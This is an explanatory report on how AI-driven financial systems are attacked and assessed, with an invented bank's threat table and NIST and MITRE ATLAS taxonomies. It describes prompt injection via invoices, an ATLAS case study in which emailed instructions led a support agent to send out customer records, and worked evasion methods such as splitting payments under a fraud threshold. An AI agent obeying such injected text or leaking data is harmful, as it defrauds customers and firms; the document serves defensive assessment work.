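# Security risks of AI-driven financial systems and how they differ from conventional software risks

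## How model-driven systems differ from rule-based software

Banks, insurers and trading firms use models to make many of their decisions. These models are mathematical functions that software fits to past data. Card issuers use them to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and lenders use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. A system whose decisions come from such a model is a *model-driven system*. *Rule-based software* follows conditions that people wrote and can read, such as "block payments above £1,000". Criminals attack both, but they can make a model-driven system fail through its ordinary inputs, or through the data used to fit its model, without finding a bug in the code or breaking in. A firm that checks only for bugs and break-ins will miss such attacks.

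Bank regulators already make a similar distinction between models and rule-based software. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, so it offers little help to banks that use chatbots or software agents.

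Finance uses roughly four kinds of model-driven system. *Scoring models* take a record, such as a payment, a loan application or a passport photograph, and return a number. *Trading models* forecast prices or choose orders. *Language-model assistants* answer customers or summarise loan files using a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Agents* are language models connected to tools, so they can plan and take actions such as sending a payment. Assistants and agents may use the same underlying model, but a person usually reads an assistant's answer before any money moves, while an agent may move money without human review.

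*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, argues that models now often make the main decision where they once advised a person, and that one model's output frequently triggers the next automated step. A small error can then spread. For example, a wrongly blocked payment might lower a customer's risk rating, and that rating might end up in the data for the next version of the model.

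### From past data to a decision

To build a fraud model, engineers collect past payments, each with a label of "fraud" or "genuine", and choose a function with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Training software adjusts the parameters, over many passes, to shrink the gap between the function's outputs and the labels. For a very small model the result might be:

z = −5 + 2 × (new payee) + 1.5 × (night-time) + (amount in £ thousands)

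score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

New payee and night-time are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score always lies between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented. Real models can have thousands or millions of parameters, and nobody chooses them by hand.

The score has no effect until the bank sets a *decision threshold*, the score above or below which the system acts. Suppose the bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.8. If a thief sends £3,800 to a new payee at night, z is 2.3 and the score is 0.91, so the system blocks the payment. The same payment at noon has a z of 0.8 and a score of 0.69, so it goes through.

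The noon payment is an example of *evasion*, changing an input so that a deployed model gives the answer the attacker wants. *Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data or the model's parameters so that the model learns the wrong thing, for instance by adding fraudulent payments to the file of genuine ones. *Model extraction* is rebuilding a model, exactly or closely, from its answers to queries. A thief who could submit test payments and see their scores could work out that night-time adds 1.5 to z without seeing the formula. *Prompt injection* is text that a language model reads as data but follows as an instruction, such as a line hidden in an invoice that orders a payments agent to use a different account number.

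Zeng and colleagues sort the published attacks into seventeen subtypes across three stages of a system's life: training and updating, deployment, and later operation. The attacks include deepfakes (forged faces or voices) that get past a bank's identity checks.

### Where the two part ways

Testers can check rule-based software against a specification. If the rule is to block payments above £1,000 and a payment of £1,200 goes through, the program is wrong. Testers cannot check a credit model's individual scores this way, because nobody knows at the time of application whether a borrower will repay. The bank finds out years later, and it never finds out for the applicants it rejected. People can specify a goal, such as few defaults, and some limits, such as characteristics the model must not use, but they cannot specify the right output for each applicant. A single odd score therefore does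 not prove a fault, and a successful attack can look like an ordinary misjudgement.

A model's behaviour depends on its training data as much as on its code. Two banks could run identical training code on different customer histories and end up treating the same applicant differently, and a reviewer who read only the code would not find the reason. A firm that restricts access to its code but lets many employees edit its training records therefore leaves the model open to tampering. For example, a clerk who marks disputed payments as "fraud" or "customer error" can influence how the next version of the model classifies payments.

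Many classic software attacks use malformed input. For example, an attacker enters a database command in a web form's surname field, and a bug lets the command run. Programmers fix this by rejecting anything that is not a surname. A thief's payment can pass such checks because the account exists, the format is right and the customer has enough money. Zeng and colleagues' main contrast with conventional software is that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels and exploit the way models learn and infer instead of mistakes in the code. Spammers did much the same to learned email filters two decades ago by padding their messages with harmless words.

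Written rules also have gaps that thieves can exploit. Anyone who knows of a £1,000 limit, for example, can send £999 twice. But a person can spot that gap by reading the rule, while finding the gaps in a model with a million parameters takes a lot of trial and error, and a thief may find them before the bank does.

A model-driven system also makes errors when it is working as designed. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the genuine payments. Each day the bank misses 100 fraudulent payments and blocks 4,995 genuine ones along with 900 fraudulent ones. A rule that blocks payments over £1,000 also stops genuine payments, but anyone can tell in advance which ones. With the model, the bank knows only the error rate, and it sets the threshold to balance missed fraud against annoyed customers.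 An attacker who learns what the 100 missed payments have in common can make fraudulent payments with the same features, and for a while the daily totals will hardly change.

A scoring model with fixed parameters normally returns the same score for the same input, but a language model's output often varies. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one by a weighted random draw, so a customer who asks an assistant twice whether a fee applies can get two different answers. Firms can switch off the random draw, which removes most of the variation, but small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still occasionally change an answer. One clean test run therefore proves little. If an assistant discloses another customer's balance once in every 200 attempts, there is a 78% chance that a test of 50 attempts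 will show no leaks.

| | Rule-based software | Model-driven system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Conditions in the code | Parameters fitted to data, plus a threshold |
| How a tester finds a wrong output | Comparison with the specification | Comparison with later outcomes, over many cases |
| Typical harmful input | Malformed, or just inside a known limit | Valid and ordinary-looking |
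| Wrong decisions on a normal day | Predictable from the rule | Known only as a rate |
| Same input twice | Same output | Same score; language models may vary |
| Repair | Change the faulty lines | Retrain, move the threshold or restrict the system |

### Knight Capital and Zillow

Two large losses, neither of them the work of an attacker, show how differently the two sorts of system fail.

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router was rule-based software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. On 1 August 2012 the router ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could trace the failure to specific pieces of code and the dates people had changed them.

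According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, which reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the flag reached that server, Power Peg started and, because the counter had been moved, did not stop when the orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about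 $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

An internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened that morning, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

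Zillow, a US property website, lost more money over a longer period. From 2018 its Zillow Offers business bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. The business depended on forecasting what a home would sell for three to six months ahead. In November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of such losses in the fourth.

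Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter, sold only 3,032, and lost $304 million on the programme. That loss figure was only the write-down; the division that ran the programme lost $422 million before tax. For the whole of 2021, The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the loss at $880 million, and Input's *Zillow lost close to a billion flipping houses* put it at $881 million. Zillow's accounts show that the division lost $539 million in the first nine months, so the press totals imply a loss of about $340 million in the last three, which fits the company's forecasts. Zillow lost this money while US home prices rose by an average of 17.5%, according to Input.

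Zillow blamed its forecasts and reported no fault in its code. On the company's earnings call, Zillow Group (2021) said it had aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on each home. It instead gained 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reported that Rich Barton, the chief executive, called the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible". By this account, the cause was a form of *drift*, a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome being predicted, that makes the model less accurate. The pandemic first froze the housing market and then drove prices up at a rate unprecedented in the company's data.

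*Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reports a different explanation from Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford. He argued that algorithmic home buyers suffer from adverse selection because owners know things about their homes that the model does not capture, such as noise or a neglected house next door, and the owners of flawed homes are the most eager to accept. Suppose a model values 1,000 homes, each truly worth $400,000, and offers half the owners $420,000 and the other half $380,000. Its average error is zero. But if 90 of the owners with high offers accept and only 10 of those with low offers do, the company buys 100 homes at an average of $416,000 and overpays by $16,000 on each. Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer, which left plenty of room for adverse selection but does not prove that it occurred.

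Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. They allege that in mid-2021, to catch up with competitors, Zillow raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% above the prices set by its algorithms and analysts, according to the judge's summary in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). The same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2024) describes increases of up to 7%, also based on the complaint. The investors further allege that Zillow squeezed its renovation contractors until many refused work, leaving it with a backlog of homes it could not sell. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. The judge has set a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

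The explanations are compatible. Adverse selection alone would produce steady overpayment, which does not fit well with a healthy second-quarter profit unless rising prices hid the problem until then. The swing from the second quarter to the fourth was 11 to 13 percentage points, and increases of 4% to 8% could account for much but probably not all of it. Seru also believed that Zillow had bid more than its model predicted for standard homes, which would mean that people overriding the algorithm caused part of the failure.

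The SEC could identify the server, the flag and the missing check at Knight, but nearly five years after Zillow closed its programme, the parties still disagree about whether the market, the model or the managers caused the losses. Sellers who declined low offers and accepted high ones, without meaning any harm, would have caused Zillow losses much like those from a deliberate attack on its pricing model.

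### Why a model's weakness does not patch like a bug

A software patch is a small change that removes a known fault and leaves everything else as it was. People may naturally expect engineers to fix a model the same way when someone reports a noon payment that slipped through.

The bank in the earlier example could stop that payment, which scored 0.69, by lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. But the system would then also block a customer who pays £5,500 at noon to a builder she has used for years, because her payment scores 0.62. Or the bank could keep the threshold at 0.8 and retrain the model with more frauds of this kind in the data. Suppose that retraining raises the weight on a new payee from 2 to 3. The system now blocks the thief's payment, which scores 0.86, but it also blocks an honest payment of £3,500 to a new payee at noon, whose score rises from 0.62 to 0.82. The thief can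 then get through again by cutting his payment to £3,300, which scores 0.79.

A person can work out these side effects on paper when the formula has four numbers, but nobody can list in advance the decisions that will change when a model with a million parameters is retrained. The bank has to run the old and new versions over a large sample of past payments and count the differences, and it then learns only about payments like those in the sample. Zeng and colleagues add that researchers have tested many proposed defences only on simplified benchmarks and not under real financial conditions, so a firm has reason to doubt a supplier's claim to have fixed a weakness until it has tried the fix on its own data.

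The bank can also add a written rule, such as holding every payment above £3,000 to a new payee until someone has phoned the customer. As with a patch, staff can predict exactly which payments the rule will affect. It does not repair the model, and a thief can still try £2,900, but it caps what he gains from each attempt. Such limits are often the better choice. Zillow applied the most drastic limit available when Barton closed the business. He told investors that the company could have blamed freak events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would have been naive to assume such events would not recur.

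Some weaknesses in model-driven systems are ordinary bugs that engineers should patch, such as a data feed that silently drops a column or a service that lets a stranger submit unlimited queries. Conventional repairs can also go wrong. During the crisis at Knight Capital, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too. A correct reading of the code would have prevented that mistake, but reading a model's parameters can't give engineers the same assurance.

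### What stays the same

Models run on ordinary software. Their servers need security updates, their data comes from password-protected databases, and they answer through interfaces that may check callers' credentials badly. Zeng and colleagues call the threats to financial AI fundamentally algorithmic, but their survey excluded studies that dealt only with conventional cybersecurity. Their seventeen subtypes illustrate the range of attacks on models, but cannot be used to judge whether these attacks are more common or more costly than password theft.

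The controls that Knight lacked would work equally well for a learned trading model because they don't depend on how the system reaches its decisions. These controls are a second person to check each release, a comparison of the orders leaving a system with those entering it, a firm-wide limit that automatically halts trading, and written instructions on when to disconnect.

An intruder with an administrator's password can stop the bank's system from blocking anything by setting the decision threshold to 1, which no score in the fraud model can exceed. The intruder then does not need a cleverly timed payment.

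## Listing the systems, the attackers and the possible losses

A security assessment starts with a list of every model and agent the firm uses. For each one, the assessor maps where its inputs come from and what its outputs trigger, then writes down who might attack it and what the firm could lose. This often takes longer than expected because no one in the firm knows about all the models.

### Finding the models

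Firms usually keep a register of their software that lists each program's version, owner and server. For rule-based software, that covers most of what a security team needs. For a model, the assessor also has to record its training data, who can edit those data, its decision threshold and what the system can do without a person's approval. The assessor should record the model's version too, because a supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing anything on the firm's own computers.

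Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note by a US law firm, advises banks to inventory their AI and agents. A bank can easily list the models it trained itself, but others are built into products it buys. A bank that buys an identity-check service, a document scanner and a customer database may acquire three models that no department asked for. Staff who are asked which AI they use will probably leave these out. The assessor can instead read the supplier contracts, ask each supplier which features use a model, and search network logs for traffic to outside model services.

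Such products are common. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms reported workflows built on outside companies' foundation models, large general-purpose models that firms adapt to their own tasks. At least 57% were piloting or using AI to detect fraud, and 54% to model credit risk. Agents have also spread quickly, and 52% of firms reported adopting them (29% in pilots and 23% further along).

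The 52% adoption figure is too high for a typical bank, because the survey covered more fintechs (younger financial firms built around technology) than traditional institutions. Agent adoption was 57% among the 203 fintechs and 45% among the 149 traditional firms. The survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News. It also counted a firm as an adopter if its only agent was a pilot that never handles a payment. Still, an assessor at a traditional bank has a fair chance of finding an agent somewhere.

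Once the list exists, the assessor traces each input back to whoever can write it, and each output forward until money moves, data leaves the bank or the result ends up in training data. This gives the *attack surface*, all the points where an outsider or insider can influence a system or learn from it. For a conventional program, security staff look mainly at logins, network connections and input forms. The attack surface of a fraud model also includes the shop where a thief uses a stolen card and the desk where a clerk handles the victim's complaint.

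### An invented bank

Larkfield Bank is an invented British bank with three model-driven systems. All its figures are invented too.

Larkfield's card-fraud model scores a million card payments a day and blocks those it scores above 0.8. As in the earlier example, about 1,000 of the payments are fraudulent and the model misses 100 of them. The average fraudulent payment is £80. Larkfield's engineers built the model and retrain it every month on past payments, which clerks label after customers dispute them. One input is a risk score that another company's model gives the customer's phone or computer.

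The loan assistant is a language model from an outside supplier. It reads the payslips, bank statements and letters that applicants upload and writes a one-page summary for a loan officer, who decides on loans of up to £25,000. It also emails applicants to ask for missing papers, and nobody checks those emails.

The payments agent, which runs on the same language model, pays invoices for Larkfield's business customers. It reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches them to orders and sends the money by bank transfer. It handles 400 invoices a day. It can add new payees and can pay up to £5,000 at a time without approval, and Larkfield has not limited its daily total.

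When Larkfield's assessor draws the connections, she finds that no fraud model checks the agent's payments. The payments team had assumed that one did, but the bank's only fraud model scores card payments, and the agent sends bank transfers. She also finds that loan officers can see how often the bank has blocked an applicant's card, so a mistake by the card-fraud model can count against the applicant.

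### What to record about an attacker

The assessor writes down each attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and the resources the attack would take. Listing only "hackers" is too vague, because a loan applicant who wants £25,000 and a criminal who wants other applicants' payslips would attack the same assistant in different ways.

An attacker's access to a model is different from his knowledge of it. A thief who pays with stolen cards can put as many inputs into the fraud model as he has cards, but he learns only whether each payment went through. Security researchers call this *black-box* access, meaning that the attacker sees only the model's answers. With *white-box* access he knows the parameters, as an engineer would if she took a copy of the model when she left the bank. The assessor should assume that a black-box attacker learns a little more about the model from each answer.

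Whether an attack is worth trying often depends on its cost. Suppose a thief buys 100 stolen card numbers at £10 each and tries to buy £80 of goods with each one. Larkfield's model catches 90% of fraud, so he gets £800 of goods for £1,000 and gives up. If he learns to imitate the payments that the model misses and gets 30% of his purchases through, the fraud becomes profitable, because he gets £2,400 of goods for the same £1,000.

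### Using the NIST taxonomy

An assessor who lists attacks from scratch will forget some. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that helps fill in the list. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It does not classify them by cost, so the assessor has to add that.

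The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as Larkfield's card-fraud model, from generative AI, such as its two language-model systems. For both, an index groups attacks by whether they harm availability (the system stops working properly), integrity (it gives wrong outputs) or privacy. It also has a group for attacks through suppliers and, for generative AI, one for misuse.

Larkfield's assessor checks the index for attacks that apply to the card-fraud model and finds evasion, poisoning and model extraction. She also finds *membership inference*, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a given person's record was in its training data, and the *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and activates with a chosen trigger. The index also lists energy-latency attacks, which she might not have thought of. These use inputs that make a model slow or expensive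 to run, and they matter for card payments because the shop is waiting for an answer.

Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so the payments agent needs more than one entry for it. An assessor who writes "prompt injection" only once will probably be thinking of stolen money, and may forget that the same attack could make the agent send out a customer's invoices or stop paying altogether.

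The taxonomy leaves out unintentional errors, such as inaccuracy, so it would not cover Zillow's home sellers, for example. It also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, which Vassilev and colleagues say depends on the use. Larkfield therefore needs its own entry for ordinary error and its own limit on losses.

### Using MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, such as gathering information or stealing passwords. It lists techniques for achieving each aim, and its case studies show how attackers and researchers have used techniques in sequence.

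One case study involves an agent similar to Larkfield's payments agent. The researchers started with little more than a support email address, which they found on an organisation's website and thought an agent might be monitoring. They sent it an email telling any agent that read it to reply to a different address. When a reply came, they knew that an agent was reading the mailbox, that incoming email triggered it and that it could send email. With more messages, they found that it could open a file of account owners and retrieve records from the customer database. They then asked it to send them everything, and it did.

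Each technique in ATLAS has a label showing how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" techniques as those that have worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" techniques as those that have worked in tests against realistic systems, and "realized" techniques as those that have appeared in real attacks. The labels help an assessor decide what to test first, but they cover all industries, and criminals may find a technique worth using against a bank even if they have not used it elsewhere.

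The ATLAS catalogue is growing fast, especially on agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the latest phase of a project with firms including Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and an undated page from EC-Council, a training body, gives 57. An assessor should therefore record the ATLAS version on the threat list and check for additions.

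Some case studies come from tests rather than crimes, so more case studies do not necessarily mean more crimes. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes one in which the attacker replaces the phone's camera feed during a bank-style identity check. iProov, a company that sells identity checks, produced it through *red-teaming*, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker would.

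For finance, the main gap in ATLAS is that it has no tactic for turning a fooled model into cash, though its "impact" tactic covers harm to the victim. MITRE's separate fraud framework for banks, *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), includes this as "monetization". It also has "positioning", which covers preparations such as changing an account's settings after breaking into it.

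The bank can also stop the thief at the monetization stage. If the card thief can resell his £2,400 of goods only at half price, he earns £1,200 on an outlay of £1,000, and a few cancelled deliveries would wipe out his profit without any change to the fraud model. Bergeron and colleagues include only fraud that relies partly on digital methods and whose effects the bank can see, so their framework helps less with attacks that nobody has noticed yet. An assessor can use ATLAS to work out how someone might fool the model, and the fraud framework to work out how that person would make money from it.

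### Larkfield's threat table

| System | Attacker and goal | Access | Knowledge | Attacker's cost | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud model | Thief: get payments on stolen cards through | Makes payments | Black-box | £10 a card | £80 a payment; £80,000 a day if the model missed all current fraud |
| Card-fraud model | Bribed clerk: train the model to accept one shop's payments | Edits fraud labels | Labelling rules, but not the parameters | Bribe and risk of arrest | £80 a payment, perhaps for months |
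| Card-fraud model | Fraud ring: build a copy to practise on | Makes many small payments | Black-box | Hundreds of cards | Little directly, but later fraud becomes cheaper |
| Loan assistant | Applicant: get a false income into the summary | Uploads documents | None needed at first | Almost nothing | Up to £25,000 a loan |
| Loan assistant | Data thief: obtain other applicants' papers | Uploads documents and receives emails | Must discover which files it can open | Hours of trial and error | Private data, compensation and fines |
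| Payments agent | False supplier: divert a payment | Emails an invoice | Names of a customer and its supplier | An account to receive the money | £5,000 a payment; £2 million a day at worst |
| Payments agent | Extortionist: stop payments | Emails thousands of invoices | Almost none | Almost nothing | Late payments and higher running costs |
| Loan assistant and payments agent | Intruder at the supplier: alter the shared model | Supplier's systems | White-box | High | Losses on both systems at once |

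The daily figures are rough. The £80,000 is 1,000 fraudulent payments of £80 each, but if the model stopped working, thieves would soon send more. The £2 million is the loss if an attacker diverts all 400 of a day's invoices, at £5,000 each. Larkfield's assessor doesn't expect that to happen, but she records it because nothing in the current set-up would prevent it.

Criminals also use AI to attack banks, for example to write phishing emails, forge voices or find bugs in software. Regulators have stepped up their warnings about AI in finance since Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that experts regard as a serious cybersecurity challenge for banks (Reuters, in TechCentral, 2026). *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about threats, lists AI-generated attacks separately from prompt injection and poisoning. Attacks that use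 AI need different defences from attacks on AI models. If a criminal uses AI to find a bug in Larkfield's customer database, the bank needs to fix the bug, and testing the loan assistant will not help. Some attacks belong to both kinds, such as a forged face that fools a face-recognition model. Larkfield's table covers attacks on its models, whatever tools the attacker uses.

### How often these attacks happen

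There is little public evidence on how often criminals attack financial models. The Global Risk Institute's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an early Microsoft survey which found that 25 of 28 firms had no protection against attacks on their models. One bank said it wanted to protect the client data in its models but had no plan for doing so. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it counted missing defences, which are weak evidence of how many attacks took place.

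The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's much larger survey measured concern, not how often models are attacked. Half of the financial firms and 57% of the regulators named cyber threats from "adversarial AI" among the main risks. The report cites Mythos to support this concern, so some respondents may have been thinking of attacks made with AI rather than attacks on it. The survey also found that 59% of regulators worried about cyber and operational resilience, compared with 32% of the companies that sell AI.

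Fraud statistics don't show how often thieves exploit weaknesses in AI models. MITRE (2026) puts the cost of financial fraud to banks at $13.7 billion in 2024, but a bank normally records a fraudulent payment as fraud whether the thief was lucky or had worked out what the model misses. ATLAS case studies don't show this either, because they include research and tests and leave out attacks that victims never noticed or reported.

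Larkfield's assessor therefore cannot rank her entries by multiplying each loss by a known probability. She can estimate how much an attack would cost the attacker and how much the bank could lose, and she can rank the systems by what they can do.

### Ranking the systems

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its bank examiners, in which it calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order. The framework suggests ranking a system by the potential consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, but not by its technical sophistication. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Staff can delete a faulty draft, but a faulty transaction may already have left the bank by the time they notice it.

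The OCC's framework has four example tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, and Tier 4 as systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that examiners may also consider whether a bank can reverse the system's actions. The OCC requires no scoring formula and does not expect banks to grade themselves with the framework. Larkfield, a British bank, is outside the OCC's authority, but its assessor borrows the idea.

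She puts the payments agent in Tier 1 because it could lose £2 million in a day, transfers are hard to recall, and nobody looks at payments of £5,000 or less before they go out. The card-fraud model also acts on its own, but one wrong decision costs about £80, and a customer can phone to have a card unblocked. She puts it in Tier 2 because it makes a million decisions a day. This placement is her own judgement, since the OCC wrote its framework mainly for generative and agentic systems.

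The loan assistant goes in Tier 3. A loan officer makes the decision, but the assistant handles private documents and sends emails that nobody checks, so it does not qualify for Tier 4. If the officer approves 60 loans a day from the summaries and never opens a payslip, any false income in a summary carries over into her decision, and the assistant belongs in Tier 2. Oversight of agents can be even weaker. TechCentral reported a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that agents could deviate from a firm's intentions without staff noticing.

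The assistant and the agent use the same language model but are two tiers apart. The card-fraud model is technically the simplest of the three systems, but it ranks above the assistant.

Sophistication still matters when two systems have the same authority. Larkfield could replace its agent with a short script that pays invoices of up to £5,000, but only to accounts already on file. The script could pay the wrong supplier if someone had entered the wrong account number, but a sentence hidden in an invoice could not make it add a new payee. The language model can read that sentence and might act on it.

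## Testing models that screen payments, borrowers and identities

Larkfield's card-fraud model is a good place to start testing because evasion is easy to describe for it. A thief with a stolen card can change some things about a payment but not others, and he succeeds if the payment's score stays at or below the decision threshold. Borrowers can try evasion on credit models, companies on models that look for accounting fraud, and impostors on identity checks. These groups control different inputs and face different costs, so an assessor has to test each kind of model separately.

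### The attacker's problem

Call the payment that the thief would like to make x, and the payment that he actually sends x′. His problem is:

choose x′ to minimise cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≤ threshold and x′ being feasible

Many changes aren't feasible. The thief cannot alter the age of the account or the customer's past spending. The values he can alter have to stay plausible, since no shop will sell a television for £3, and the payment has to remain worth making. Making these changes also takes money, effort and time, and he risks losing the card.

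Take an invented model that is simpler than Larkfield's:

z = −3 + 0.002 × (amount in £) + 1.5 × (new device) + 1 × (night)

The bank turns z into a score as before and blocks a payment when z exceeds 0, which is the same as a score above 0.5.

If the thief sends £1,200 at night from a new device, z is 1.9 and the score is 0.87, so the bank blocks the payment. If he waits until morning, z falls to 0.9 and the score to 0.71, which is still high enough to be blocked. But if he sends two payments of £600 in the daytime, each has a z of −0.3 and a score of 0.43, and both go through.

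At night, the attacker would have to split the £1,200 into five payments of no more than £250 each. By day, he could get the whole amount through at once from the customer's own phone, with a z of −0.6, but he would first have to steal or infect the phone. Waiting a few hours and splitting the payment is easier, provided the customer doesn't report the card in the meantime.

The bank can close this gap by scoring the total sent from a device over the past day instead of each amount alone. The first £600 still goes through, but the second brings the total to £1,200 and z to 0.9. Real fraud models use many such totals and averages, known as *aggregated features*, and a thief usually cannot see the history behind them.

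### Fixed limits and learned limits

People were evading financial controls long before banks used machine learning. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report.

The invented model has only three inputs, so its owner can list its gaps almost as easily as those of a written rule. It lets through payments of up to £250 from a new device at night, £750 from a new device by day, £1,000 from a known device at night and £1,500 from a known device by day. A model with thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible combinations of inputs. In many models the effect of each input also depends on the others, so the owner cannot summarise the gaps in a short list of limits. The bank can still search for gaps faster than a thief can, and without losing any cards.

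### How attackers find a change that works

An attacker with white-box access can calculate which changes will help him. He works out the gradient, which tells him how quickly the model's error grows as each input changes. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) moves every input by the same amount in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x)

Here ε is the size of the move. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, returns the input to the permitted range if it has moved outside it. *DeepFool* estimates the smallest change that would flip the decision, then changes the input by slightly more than that. Few attackers know the parameters of a bank's model, but the bank's testers do, and they can use these methods to look for the worst case.

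A black-box attacker can find a payment limit by trial and error. Suppose a thief has six stolen cards, each on a new device, and pays by day. He guesses that the invented bank's limit is below £1,600, so he starts with £800. The bank declines that payment, approves £400, £600, £700 and £750, and then declines £775. After six payments he knows the limit to within £25. The two declined cards may now be useless, but he has taken £2,450.

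A search over dozens of inputs takes far more attempts, but an attacker can shorten it by first working out which few inputs are worth changing. Zeng and colleagues report that Pandey and colleagues (2023) did this with a card-fraud model and cut the number of queries by about 75%. Zeng and colleagues also describe attacks by Fursov and colleagues (2021) on models that read a customer's sequence of transactions. Changing one or two transactions succeeded more than 80% of the time in black-box tests.

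In a *transfer attack*, the attacker trains his own model on data similar to the bank's, finds changes to the inputs that fool it, and then tries them on the bank's model. This can work because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. The attacker may also be able to copy the bank's model by using its outputs, which is a separate risk to test.

### Transfer attacks on card-fraud models

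Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested a transfer attack on a public set of 284,807 card payments, only 492 of them fraudulent, that European cardholders made over two days in 2013. The team trained a logistic regression, which has the same form as the invented model above, then used FGSM with full access to the model's parameters to alter the frauds it had caught.

The model's *recall*, the share of frauds it catches, fell from 92% to 56%. The test set, a fifth of the data, would contain about 98 frauds, so the attack got roughly 35 more of them through. Larger changes to the payments did not lower recall further. Zeng and colleagues then tried the altered payments on a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, and report that the forest also misclassified 94% of them. A bank therefore can't assume that running two different kinds of model will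 stop an attack that works on one of them.

These results don't give a thief a usable method. To protect customers, the publishers of the data had replaced most of the original inputs with 28 anonymous mixtures of them. FGSM changed each mixture by about 2.2, and nobody outside the company that supplied the data knows which real payment, if any, would produce those values. The changes were also not very subtle, since several mixtures started close to zero in the one altered fraud that Fok and colleagues list in full. They also trained both models on the same data, while a thief would have to find labelled payments that resembled the bank's. The 94% is therefore close to a best case for the attacker, and it comes from at most about 90 altered frauds.

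### How many attempts a thief gets

A common objection to this research is that real fraudsters cannot practise freely. They have a limited supply of cards, the bank blocks the ones that look suspicious, and a payment that seems to succeed may fail later.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, designed an attack that accounts for most of these limits. They point out that a fraudster can't practise first, because every query is also an attempted theft. They assume the attacker knows how the bank builds the model's inputs but not the model's parameters. He also doesn't need to know the past transactions of the card or the shop's terminal. Earlier attacks on the fraud-detection system BankSealer assumed that the thief had put malware on the customer's device to read those transactions, which is much harder than stealing a card number.

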